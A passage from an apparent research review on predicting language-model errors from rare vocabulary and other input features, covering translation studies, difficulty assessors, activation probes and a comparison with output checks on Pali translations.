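A model's average score on medical questions could hide poor results on rare diseases. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that current evaluation practices obscure how models handle rare knowledge. But comparing common and rare diseases would not isolate the effect of rarity, because rare diseases are difficult for doctors too. A patient with a headache is much more likely to have migraine than a brain tumour, so a good diagnostician starts from the common explanation and will sometimes miss the rare one. A model that does the same may be reasoning correctly, even if most of its errors are on rare diseases.

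Questions about drugs would be a cleaner test, because the correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on how many people take it. A preference for common answers would therefore be a mistake. Researchers could ask the same questions about common and rare drugs, and check that pharmacists with a reference book answer both equally well.

Programming combines general skills with arbitrary facts. If Li is right about the difference, rarity should matter less for the logic of a program than for the names of functions in a little-used library, which a programmer has to know or look up. Researchers could test this by setting the same tasks in common and uncommon programming languages, with and without documentation. Warnings based on the input may also be less necessary in programming than in translation, since a program that calls a nonexistent function will usually fail when someone runs it.

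### Modern translation

The most direct test in a modern language is in *Salute the Classic* (2024), which trained an older model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to translate German into English and grouped the German words by frequency. For words that occurred three or four times, 35 percent of the translations were correct, compared with 68 percent for words that occurred between 2,000 and 3,999 times. The model also left out 13 percent of the rare words.

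A smaller, conventional translation system did better than Llama 2 on the rare words (42 percent correct) and worse on the common ones (60 percent). It had learned from 10 million sentence pairs, whereas Llama 2 had only 100,000 on top of its general training. The extra examples may explain its advantage on rare words. But the comparison of rare and common words didn't control for other differences between them. Many rare German words are long compounds, which could be harder to translate even if they were common.

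In the same study, a version of Llama 2 trained on medical translations translated *Tatort* (crime scene) as the scene of an accident. "Accident" is common in medical writing, so the training appears to have led the model to replace the right word with a more familiar one.

Recent work covers far more systems but measures rarity less directly. Qian and Scherrer compared languages rather than words, and found that translations between two non-English languages consistently scored lower than translations to or from English. Reasoning models produced more tokens when translating into languages that their vocabulary covers poorly, but the effect on quality varied by model.

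*HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems on translation, using 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English sentences from 12 fields. An AI model had rated each pair for difficulty, specialist knowledge and number of technical terms. Average quality was lower on the harder sentences, but the drop was much smaller for better systems. It fell from 91.4 to 86.0 out of 100 for the best seven, which included GPT-5.5, and from 81.4 to 63.0 for the weakest seven. This is only indirect evidence about rarity, because a sentence can be difficult without containing rare words and a second AI model scored the translations.

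Science and technology had the highest rating for specialist knowledge, yet the systems matched 66 percent of its terms, more than in any other field. They did worst on history, where they matched 45 percent of terms and had the lowest overall quality. Li and colleagues attribute the result for science and technology to the standard names of technical concepts, and the result for history to old-fashioned language, personal names and the titles of officials. This fits the Galen study, where technical vocabulary was a problem mainly when it was also obscure. The percentages probably understate accuracy, because a correct synonym counts as a miss.

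Models can get even current scientific terms wrong. Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 English terms from earth science and language technology. The scores ranged from 0.44 for GPT-4o to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale where 1 means the model always ranked the right term first. One model translated "megathrust earthquake" as *séisme de mégaséquence*, which sounds plausible but is wrong. Minder and colleagues didn't measure how rare the terms were, so the results don't show whether rarity caused the errors.

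### Supplying a glossary

If missing vocabulary causes the errors, giving the model the right terms should remove them. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that tested this. Teams translated each text without a glossary, with the correct technical terms, and with a glossary of other words from the same text. The last condition is an important control because any glossary taken from a human translation contains part of the answer.

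The first task used sentences from business software manuals, most with one or two technical terms. These are the averages for one of the two top-ranked systems, which used OpenAI's o3, across German, Russian and Spanish:

| Glossary | Similarity to the human translation | Technical terms matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | not reported |
| Other words from the sentence | 68.1 | 49.2% |
| Correct technical terms | 71.0 | 99.1% |

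The correct glossary removed nearly all the terminology errors. It also raised similarity by 7.4 points, but the control showed that 4.5 of those points came from supplying any words at all, rather than from the technical terms.

The organisers chose sentences in which human editors had corrected a machine's terminology, so the 49 percent is not a typical success rate. The terms were also not necessarily rare, since many software terms, such as "consumption model", are made of ordinary words to which a company has given a fixed meaning. The glossary would fix an error on such a term just as well as one on the name of an obscure mineral, so this result doesn't show that rarity caused the errors.

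Glossaries worked less well for long documents. The second task used annual reports from Hong Kong's monetary authority, with glossaries of up to 1,000 entries. The best system matched an average of 84 percent of terms with the correct glossary, compared with 59 percent with the control glossary. Some of the remaining 16 percent may not be errors, because the scoring requires the English term every time the Chinese one appears, and vice versa, while a good translator may use a pronoun instead. But a system can clearly fail to use the right term even when it is in a long glossary.

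The same design would help determine why the models failed on two passages from Galen's drug recipes. Researchers could give the models correct English translations of the rare words in those passages and, as a control, of the same number of ordinary words. If only the rare-word translations brought the scores up to those of the other recipes, missing vocabulary would be the main cause. If neither set did, the cause would more likely be the recipe form or errors in the Greek text.

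### Errors that rarity misses

Frequency in the training data can make an error more likely. A popular misconception may appear there thousands of times, and each repetition trains the model further toward the wrong answer. The theorems on hallucination don't cover this case because they assume every training document is true. A rarity score would rate a question about the misconception as safe, since the question's words and subject are common.

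Other errors depend on what the model must do with the words. DeepSeek-V3 gave the wrong number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although counting them requires no obscure knowledge. Long calculations can also go wrong when all the numbers and words in the question are common. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

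Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on the direction of the question. Calderon and colleagues asked about the same facts in both directions, for example where the band Oasis played their first concert and which band first played at that club. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74 percent when the order was reversed. The fact is equally rare in both cases, so its frequency can't predict the difference. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

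In law, questions about different everyday problems can have very different error rates. *Place Matters* (2025) tested models on the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and found an average hallucination rate of 65 percent for housing and 44 percent for employment.

Some models are more accurate about obscure subjects than popular ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) scored the statements that models made about 600 entities and measured popularity by the number of entries for each in Wikidata, a public database. For GPT-5.4, 69 percent of the statements about the least popular entities were correct, compared with 62 percent for the most popular. GPT-5.4 also covered more of the known facts about popular entities, so it may have made more mistakes about them because it said more. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy instead rose from 37 to 48 percent as popularity increased, while Llama 4 Scout showed no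 clear trend. A rarity score therefore needs testing on each model and task before it is relied on.

### The evidence by field

| Field | Measure of rarity | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, early models | Training documents that mention both subject and answer | BLOOM-176B: 25% correct with about 10 documents, over 55% with 10,000 | Strong, with a retraining experiment and a human comparison |
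| Factual questions, newer models | Wikipedia page views | Gemini 3 Pro recalls 63% of rare and 85% of popular stored facts, or about 83% and 96% with reasoning | Good, with a similar pattern in other leading models, but the facts may differ in other ways |
| US case law | Level of court and prominence of the case | Most inventions for district courts, fewest for the Supreme Court | Moderate, from 2023 models, with some answers easier to guess for higher courts |
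| Statutes | None counted directly | Leading models invent almost no Thai citations | Weak as a test of rarity |
| German to English translation | Frequency of the German word | Llama 2: 35% correct for rare words, 68% for common ones | Moderate, from one small, old model |
| Specialist Chinese and English translation | Difficulty rated by an AI model | Quality falls by 5 points for the best systems and 18 for the weakest | Indirect, since difficulty is not the same as rarity |

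## Other properties of the input that predict failure

Rarity doesn't predict errors in counting letters or in long calculations with ordinary numbers, so a risk score often needs other information about the input. Some of this is easy to measure, such as the length of a prompt or the number of items in it. Other predictors require running a language model on the input first, to measure how surprising each word is or to rate the skills the task requires. The most detailed signal comes from the internal state of the model that will answer, which most users can't see.

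### Length and wording

The number of words in a prompt is a weak predictor of failure. In Di Cicco's programming test, it had an AUC of 0.66. Lugoloobi and colleagues found AUCs from 0.46 to 0.73 on mathematics problems, depending on the model and its settings. Longer questions aren't always harder, since the extra words may be a helpful explanation, and a short question may ask for a difficult proof.

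The grammar of a prompt also gives information about where a model will fail. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had models label software requirements as functional (the system shall check a form) or non-functional (the system shall respond within two seconds), using prompts that defined both classes. The team took 100 pairs of definitions and had a model rewrite each pair 90 times, asking it to change one feature, such as sentence length, and keep the meaning. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then labelled 625 requirements with each of the 9,000 prompts.

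A program measured 124 linguistic features of each pair of definitions, and the team used them to predict the prompt's F1 score, which combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum). The best method, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, accounted for 42 percent of the variation in F1. Its typical error was 0.057, a real but modest improvement over the error of about 0.075 from features that carried no information.

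The most important feature was the share of noun compounds, such as "performance efficiency" or "system quality requirements". The second was average word length in characters, with words split by the grammar program. The long words were mostly terms like "maintainability" and "portability". Long lists joined by "and", some with as many as 23 items, were also associated with lower scores. Motger and colleagues recommend unpacking noun compounds, for example by writing "requirements about system quality" instead of "system quality requirements". They didn't test that advice directly, and because each rewriting changed several features at once, the compounds themselves may not have caused the lower scores.

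Lexical diversity, by contrast, predicted almost nothing. The usual measure is the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. This may look like evidence against rarity, but the two measures are quite different:

| Text | Type-token ratio | Rare-term ratio |
|---|---|---|
| We put some bread on the table | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Litharge, chalkitis, litharge, chalkitis | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 1.0 |

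Diversity depends only on how often a text repeats its own words, so a text can be very diverse without containing any rare words. The study measured diversity over stretches of 100 and 200 words, but the original definitions were only a sentence each, so the measure may have been unlikely to detect an effect. Word length is more closely related to rarity, because long words tend to be uncommon. Rarity could therefore explain part of word length's predictive value, but the study didn't count how often the words occur in a reference corpus.

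These features help a user choose between wordings of an instruction. They can't identify which of the 625 requirements a model will get wrong, because the prompt is the same for every requirement. It is also unclear how well the predictions would hold for new definitions, let alone other tasks. The team didn't keep all versions of each of the 100 original pairs together when it divided the prompts into training and test sets, so the predictor was probably trained on other versions of most of the definitions it was tested on.

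### The number of items

A model that handles one item almost perfectly can still fail when it has to process hundreds at once. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 items in a single prompt. The eight tasks included counting the positive film reviews and adding up the answers to arithmetic problems. The team used only items that all the models had answered correctly one at a time, so no item should have been difficult on its own.

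With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60 percent for every task except arithmetic. All the models did noticeably worse above 200 items, and at 2,000 none succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Shuffling the items made little difference. The models also failed more often on longer texts, but the number of items had a stronger effect than text length.

The scoring partly explains this collapse, because an answer counted as correct only if the total was exactly right. As in a long calculation, small risks add up. If a model gets each item right 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, its chances are:

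| Items | Chance of a correct total |
|---|---|
| 50 | 95% |
| 200 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 14% |

The success rate can therefore fall sharply even if the model handles each item as reliably as before. Some failures had other causes. When the test asked for an answer to each item as well as the total, nearly 30 percent of outputs at 2,000 items were too badly formatted for a program to read.

An all-or-nothing standard often makes sense in practice. Zainaldin and colleagues' strict rule is one such standard, since a single critical error fails a translation. A recipe with 30 ingredients gives a model ten times as many chances to name the wrong substance as a recipe with three, even if the ingredients are equally obscure. The number of ingredients would therefore be an easy predictor to try alongside the rare-term ratio.

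The pattern held for all eight tasks and all sixteen models, so it probably extends to other tasks that combine many small judgements. The number of items at which a model becomes unreliable is less general. Averaged over all tasks and item counts, GPT-5 succeeded 82 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38 percent. Users can reduce the risk by sending the items in small batches and having an ordinary program add up the results.

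### The model's surprise at the input

A language model assigns a probability to each word of a prompt as it reads, just as it does when it writes. Surprisal measures how unexpected the word was:

surprisal of a word = −log2 P(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Each extra bit means the word was half as likely.

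Surprisal is related to rarity. If the only information about a word is its frequency in a corpus, its surprisal is −log2(c ÷ N), where c is its count and N is the size of the corpus. This is the Zipf value on a different scale. A word that occurs once in 10 million words has a surprisal of about 23 bits without context. But after "the lead oxide known as", the rare word "litharge" might have a probability of one half, and therefore a surprisal of 1 bit. Common words can also have high surprisal, such as "table" in "the doctor prescribed a table".

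*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used these probabilities to predict when models would misread figurative language. It tested seven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five datasets. The models had to decide whether an idiom, a metaphor or a metonym (a name for one thing used to refer to another, such as "Washington" for the US government) was literal or figurative. A classifier then used the probabilities of the words in the sentence to predict which answers would be wrong.

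The simplest version used only an average, such as the mean log probability of the words. A fuller version took the average and the maximum of four measures across the sentence. Besides surprisal, these were:

- entropy, which is how uncertain the model was about what the next word would be
- contextual influence, which is how much each word helped the model predict the one after it
- a version of surprisal with a penalty for spreading probability over many possible words

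The third version added measures of the idiom or other phrase in question, which the datasets mark. These included the change in surprisal between the last word of the phrase and the word after it, and whether the most surprising word in the sentence fell inside the phrase.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for detecting errors, using a small neural network as the classifier:

| Model and dataset | Mean log probability | Whole sentence, four measures | Phrase measures added |
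|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, idioms | 0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metaphors (TroFi) | 0 | 20.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, idioms | 0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, metaphors (TroFi) | 0 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, metonymy (ConMeC) | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

A sentence's average surprisal can hide a single word that the model predicted poorly. If nine words have a surprisal of 2 bits and the tenth has 12, the average is 3 bits, the same as for a sentence in which every word has 3. The maximum distinguishes the two sentences (12 bits against 3). Idioms make the problem with averages worse, because "bucket" is easy to predict after "kick the", and its low surprisal can offset the high surprisal at the start of the phrase. A sentence about someone literally kicking a bucket may therefore have an ordinary average.

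An F1 score of zero means that the classifier caught no errors at the chosen threshold, but the average could still have ranked the sentences somewhat better than chance. A simpler classifier got 22.8 from the same average for Llama 3.1 8B on idioms. The 98.9 in the last row doesn't show that the classifier can detect errors, because flagging every answer would give the same score if the model were wrong about 98 percent of the time. The gains for the larger models are more informative, though even at their best scores in the table, the classifier misses many errors or flags many correct answers.

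Phrase measures improved prediction most for the larger models. For the smallest ones, they added little and sometimes made prediction worse. They also require someone to mark the phrase beforehand. In a technical text, a program could combine the two predictors by using corpus counts to find rare terms and measuring surprisal only there. Mi and colleagues didn't try this, and their main results don't include a test of the classifier on a kind of task missing from its training.

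The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to the words in the prompt, but not the model's answer or access to its internal state. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, so a user would have to substitute those from an open model, which may assign low probabilities to different words.

### Training an assessor

Surprisal is a property of the text for one model. An assessor can use any property of the input, because it learns from past results which ones go with failure. Building one takes four steps:

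1. Run the model on many questions with known answers and mark each result as a success or a failure.
2. Describe each question with numbers, or keep its full text.
3. Train a second model to predict success from that description.
4. Apply it to new questions before the first model answers them.

A review by Zhou and colleagues describes a small assessor that rejected nearly half of the inputs a larger model would have failed on, before the larger model ran. PredictaBoard is a benchmark for comparing such predictors. The main weakness of an assessor is that it can learn clues that work only for the tasks it has seen. If most of the geometry questions in its training data come from a hard contest, it may learn that the word "triangle" predicts failure, and then wrongly flag an easy school exercise.

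Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by describing what each question demands. In their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a language model rates each question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are Volume (the time a competent person would need) and Atypicality. A nineteenth number, Unguessability, records whether the question is open-ended or offers a limited set of answers.

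Atypicality is the scale closest to rarity. It rates how unlikely it is that a model has already met the question on the internet or in textbooks and tests. The instructions to the rater give three examples for each level, including these:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 2 |
| 1 | The derivative of sin(x) |
| 2 | 21,251 + 2,835 |
| 3 | The sum of a 16-digit number and a 17-digit number |
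| 4 | A puzzle about which of five people are liars |
| 5+ | Designs for 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations |

At level 0, exactly the same question appears many times and its answer is well known. At level 5+, probably nothing closely similar exists. The puzzle about liars gets a 4 although it contains hardly any rare words, because its combination of statements is unusual. Atypicality can therefore flag inputs that a count of rare words would miss. It is much less exact than a count, because the rater, GPT-4o, cannot look up how often a question occurs in the training data and has to judge from the question itself.

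The knowledge scales run roughly from primary school to graduate study. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 4, and each higher level reduces that share tenfold. People and GPT-4o agreed well on the ratings, averaging 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. But the five people who checked the ratings had all helped write the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

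### How well ADeLe predicts

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and collected the answers of 15 models, from the small Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. One was a random forest that predicted success from the average of the question's GloVe embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the full text.

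| Assessor | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | Expected calibration error, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | about the same | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| GloVe embeddings | not reported in the text | 0.74 | 0.03 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Another test used whole tasks that had been removed from the training data, and a harder one used whole benchmarks that had been removed. In the harder test, the AUC with ADeLe ratings fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two assessors' performance fell considerably more. On familiar tasks, reading the full text worked about as well as using 19 ratings. The main advantage of the ratings is that their predictions worsen less on new material.

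Some of this performance may come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o answered 99 percent of the questions correctly in a test of date arithmetic but only 27 percent in a test of chemistry. A predictor that only recognised the two kinds of question would get a high AUC on a mixture of them, even if it couldn't predict which chemistry questions GPT-4o would get wrong. A historian with 460 pages of Galen's drug recipes needs to rank pages that are all of one kind. GPT-4o might well give most of those pages the same rating for knowledge and atypicality, whereas their word counts would differ.

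Training and testing the random forest took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned Llama needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor. But each new question must also be rated on every scale, and GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning for each rating. Paying GPT-4o to rate a short question may cost more than having a cheap model answer it. Ratings from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed less well with people's and led to moderately worse predictions.

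Unguessability, one of the 19 numbers, isn't strictly an input-side measure, because GPT-4o received the correct answer along with the question when rating it. A user with a new question doesn't have that answer. This probably matters little for an ordinary multiple-choice question, where anyone can count the options, but Unguessability was the second most important of the 19.

Zhou and colleagues also tested smaller sets of ratings, which gives some idea of how much familiarity contributes:

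| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most important | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability predict failure fairly well on their own but add little to the other 16 ratings. Atypicality ranked tenth of the 19 in importance, and the top rating was how much a task requires a model to know the limits of its knowledge. Unusual questions often demand more reasoning or knowledge too, so the ratings for those demands can already reflect atypicality. These results are weak evidence about rarity itself, because the questions were in English, came from published benchmarks and included nothing as rare as an ancient pharmacy text.

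ADeLe can give a user a reason for its prediction that most other predictors can't. Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's ability on each scale as roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. A simple formula turns the difference between ability and demand into a chance of success on that scale:

chance on one scale = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(demand − ability))

For example, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. The formula gives it a 92 percent chance of correctly answering a question with a demand of 2 and a 38 percent chance with a demand of 5. The results for all the scales are then averaged into one prediction, with extra weight on the lowest values. The best version had an AUC of 0.76, well below the random forest's 0.84, but anyone can follow the calculation. A user could learn from it that a question needs graduate-level chemistry and that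 the model's knowledge of chemistry is below that level.

The published assessors would need updating for current models. Few of the 16,108 questions were at level 5+, and the best models in the study still answered many of those correctly. A stronger model would fail too few questions to give an assessor much to learn from. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales above 5, which will require harder questions.

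### Signals inside the model

A probe of the model's internal state is also a kind of assessor, but its description of the question comes from the model that will answer it. This should help with failures that depend on the particular model, such as gaps in what it learned. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their linear probes with question length and with TF-IDF, a method that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one question and absent from most of the others. These are the AUCs for predicting success on mathematics problems:

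| Model and setting | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, one answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, one answer | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort, majority of five answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high reasoning effort, majority of five answers | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

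The probe usually did much better, though length beat it for one small general-purpose model. On programming problems, the probe beat length for all six models and settings tested. TF-IDF is the closest thing to a rarity score in this comparison, but it learns a separate weight for each word. It might learn that models often fail on questions containing "polynomial", for example. It doesn't learn that unusual words in general are risky, and it ignores words that never appeared in its training questions.

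The team then asked whether the probes were simply detecting what people find hard. They used problems from an American mathematics contest, with difficulty ratings calculated from the results of large numbers of students. Probes trained to predict these ratings from the model's internal state had a rank correlation with them of 0.83 to 0.87. Probes trained to predict the model's own success rate did less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64.

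As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, the correlation between the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model and the difficulty for students fell, from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort. The model still wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that students found hard, including many that it solved reliably. At every level of effort, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. If the same holds outside mathematics, an expert's sense of which pages are difficult may be a poor guide to which pages a model will get wrong.

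A probe takes almost no compute to run once the model has read the prompt, and it can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each problem to whichever of five models or settings offered the best balance of predicted success and price. On one set of problems, this matched the 92 percent accuracy of the most expensive setting at about 70 percent lower cost. However, each model or setting needed its own probe, trained on its own set of marked answers.

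Evidence is mixed on whether probes transfer to new kinds of questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes, trained on trivia, also worked for other factual questions, but Lugoloobi and colleagues note that the probes reached an AUC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on school mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work for code. A probe also produces only a number, so a user who sees a high risk can't tell whether the problem is an unknown word, a long calculation or something else, and has little idea which tool would help.

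### Choosing a predictor

The predictors differ as much in what they require as in how well they work:

| Predictor | Access needed | Cost for a new input | Reason a user can check | Evidence on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-term ratio | A reference corpus | Almost none | The rare words | Varies by field and model |
| Grammar of the prompt | None | Almost none | Noun compounds, long words and lists | None beyond one task |
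| Number of items | None | Almost none | The count | Same pattern in eight tasks |
| Surprisal | Probabilities of the prompt's words | One reading by the model | The surprising words | Not tested in the main results |
| ADeLe ratings | The model's past results | 19 ratings by a second model | Demands that exceed the model's abilities | AUC of 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks |
| Fine-tuned assessor | The model's past results | One reading by a smaller model | None | AUC of 0.79 on new tasks |
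| Activation probe | The model's internal state and past results | One reading by the model | None | Good between sets of factual questions, weaker on mathematics |

The historian with a commercial chatbot can't use the activation probe, and probably can't use surprisal either. An assessor is possible, but it would need hundreds or thousands of marked translations, and the historian wants a predictor precisely because few people can mark them. An assessor trained on general benchmarks would avoid that problem but might transfer badly to Greek. The practical choices to start with are therefore the rare-term ratio and simple counts, such as the number of substances on a page.

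None of these studies compares word counts from a reference corpus with the other predictors on the same data. Atypicality and TF-IDF come closest to such counts, but the first is a model's judgement and the second learns about particular words. AUCs from different studies don't show whether the rare-term ratio predicts failure better than ADeLe. The ratio's AUC of 0.87 comes from 60 translations of 20 Greek passages, while ADeLe's 0.84 comes from thousands of English questions with a very different mix of easy and hard cases.

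Researchers could compare the scores fairly on OLMo 2, because its training data and internal state are both open. They could compute every score in the table for the same questions, train the assessors and probes on some tasks, and test all the scores on other tasks. It would be especially useful to know whether adding a corpus count to the other scores improves their predictions.

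## Warnings from the input compared with checks of the output

A check of the finished output can distinguish a good translation of a passage from a bad one, which a predictor that uses only the input cannot do, but the check takes more work. Metzger compared the two approaches on the same Pali translations, and the study was large enough to estimate how many errors each would find.

### Three translations of 15,493 passages

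The passages came from SuttaCentral, an online library of early Buddhist texts. Metzger left out titles, very short passages and those with an incomplete English version. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated the remaining 15,493 passages, for a total of 46,479 translations. Metzger chose capable models below the strongest available because they cost less and the study needed enough errors to detect.

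A panel of three models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged 3,000 of the translations. Each judge received the Pali, the translation and a published English version by Bhikkhu Sujato. A translation counted as having a major error if at least two judges found one. Major errors included reversing a negation, leaving out essential content and mishandling an important doctrinal term. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also judged 500 of the 3,000.

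Sujato's version was used only for judging. None of the risk scores depended on it, so a project could compute all of them for a text that nobody has translated.

### Correcting for the choice of sample

A random sample of 3,000 would have contained only about 90 major errors, so Metzger oversampled risky translations. He ranked all 46,479 by a preliminary score that gave equal weight to source novelty, disagreement with the other two translations, and the distance between the Pali and the English. The panel judged all of the top 500 and a sample of 500 from each of five larger groups.

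It found major errors in 207 of the 3,000, or 6.9 percent, which is far too high for the whole collection. To correct for the oversampling, Metzger multiplied each group's error rate by the size of the group:

| Group by preliminary risk | Translations | Errors in the 500 judged | Rate | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 140 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 23 | 4.6% | 405 |
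| 20–40% | 9,296 | 17 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 7 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 11 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Lowest 20% | 9,295 | 9 | 1.8% | 167 |
| All | 46,479 | 207 | | 1,363 |

The estimated 1,363 errors amount to 2.9 percent of the 46,479 translations. The 95 percent confidence interval is 2.3 to 3.5 percent, or about 1,070 to 1,630 errors. The interval is wide because errors found in the top group count once, but each error found in any other group counts as about 18, so 67 judged errors from those other groups account for 1,223 of the estimated 1,363. Another 9.3 percent of translations had a minor error.

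### What novelty finds

With a review budget of 20 percent, experts would read 9,296 translations. Metzger's estimates of recall and precision for the whole collection imply these counts:

| How the translations are ranked | Major errors found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 273 | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Unusual length | 353 | 25.9% | 3.8% |
| Distance between the Pali and the English | 497 | 36.5% | 5.4% |
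| Disagreement between translations | 557 | 40.9% | 6.0% |
| Source novelty | 664 | 48.7% | 7.1% |
| Novelty and disagreement | 826 | 60.6% | 8.9% |

Source novelty finds 2.4 times as many major errors as random checking. It is the best single score in the table and the only one available before translation. But the experts would also read 8,632 translations without a major error. About one in six of those they read would have a minor error. The translations nobody read would contain another 699 major errors.

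To measure disagreement, a program converts each of a passage's three translations into an embedding that represents its meaning, then measures how far each embedding is from the average of the other two. Adding disagreement to novelty mainly directed the experts to more serious errors. The best simple combination, which gave novelty a weight of 0.7 and disagreement 0.3, found 162 more major errors than novelty alone, but its recall for errors of any severity was 38.4 percent, compared with 39.0 percent for novelty alone.

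The 60.6 percent is somewhat optimistic, because Metzger chose the weights using the same judgements he tested them on. When he chose them using some passages and tested them on others, recall averaged 54.9 percent, or about 748 errors, and varied considerably from test to test. Measuring disagreement also takes extra translations, which measuring novelty doesn't. A project that needs only one translation of each passage would have to produce two more.

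### Translating back into Pali

Back-translation is another way to check a translation without a human translation to compare it with. A second model translates the English back into Pali, and it should be unable to restore any part of the original that the English has lost. Metzger had GPT-5.5 do this for the 3,000 judged translations and compared the resulting Pali with the original, character by character.

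Back-translation had an AUC of 0.824 for major errors, about the same as the 0.820 for novelty and disagreement combined on the same sample. The 600 riskiest translations by back-translation included 139 of the 207 major errors, and the 600 riskiest by novelty and disagreement included 147, with 128 errors in both groups. Combining all three measures raised the total to 150, only three more than without back-translation, which required 3,000 extra translations.

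### Ratings by stronger models

The most successful check was to have other models score each translation. Kocmi and Federmann introduced this method as GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment) in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023). The prompt, which *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reproduces, contains the source, the translation and a scoring scale from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar").

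Kocmi and Federmann found that GEMBA worked only with GPT-3.5 and larger models. They established its accuracy for ranking whole translation systems in modern languages. Metzger used it for a harder task, ranking individual translations from an ancient language.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated all 3,000 translations, this time without seeing Sujato's version. Their ratings averaged 95.2 for translations the panel had judged sound, 87.0 for those with a minor error and 69.3 for those with a major one. Metzger then had a weaker panel do the same. In this peer panel, the three translating models rated each other's work but never their own, and a fourth model, Kimi K2.6, made up the third rating. These are the results for the 207 major errors in the sample:

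| Check | AUC | Errors in the riskiest 300 | Errors in the riskiest 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by stronger models | 0.970 | 169 | 196 |
| Ratings by peers | 0.885 | 127 | 164 |
| Back-translation | 0.824 | 96 | 139 |
| Novelty and disagreement | 0.820 | 98 | 147 |

All four checks look better on this sample than they would on the whole collection, because the sample contains so many high-risk translations, but the comparison between them is still fair. Peer models were clearly worse at rating translations than stronger models, but even their ratings did better than the other checks. A version of COMETKiwi, a small model built to estimate translation quality, did little better than chance on Pali.

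A single very low rating also often indicated a major error. In the sample, 4.5 percent of translations got a score of 60 or below from at least one of the stronger models, and 80 percent of those had a major error. But flagging these translations caught only about half of all the major errors, so the average rating is better for ranking.

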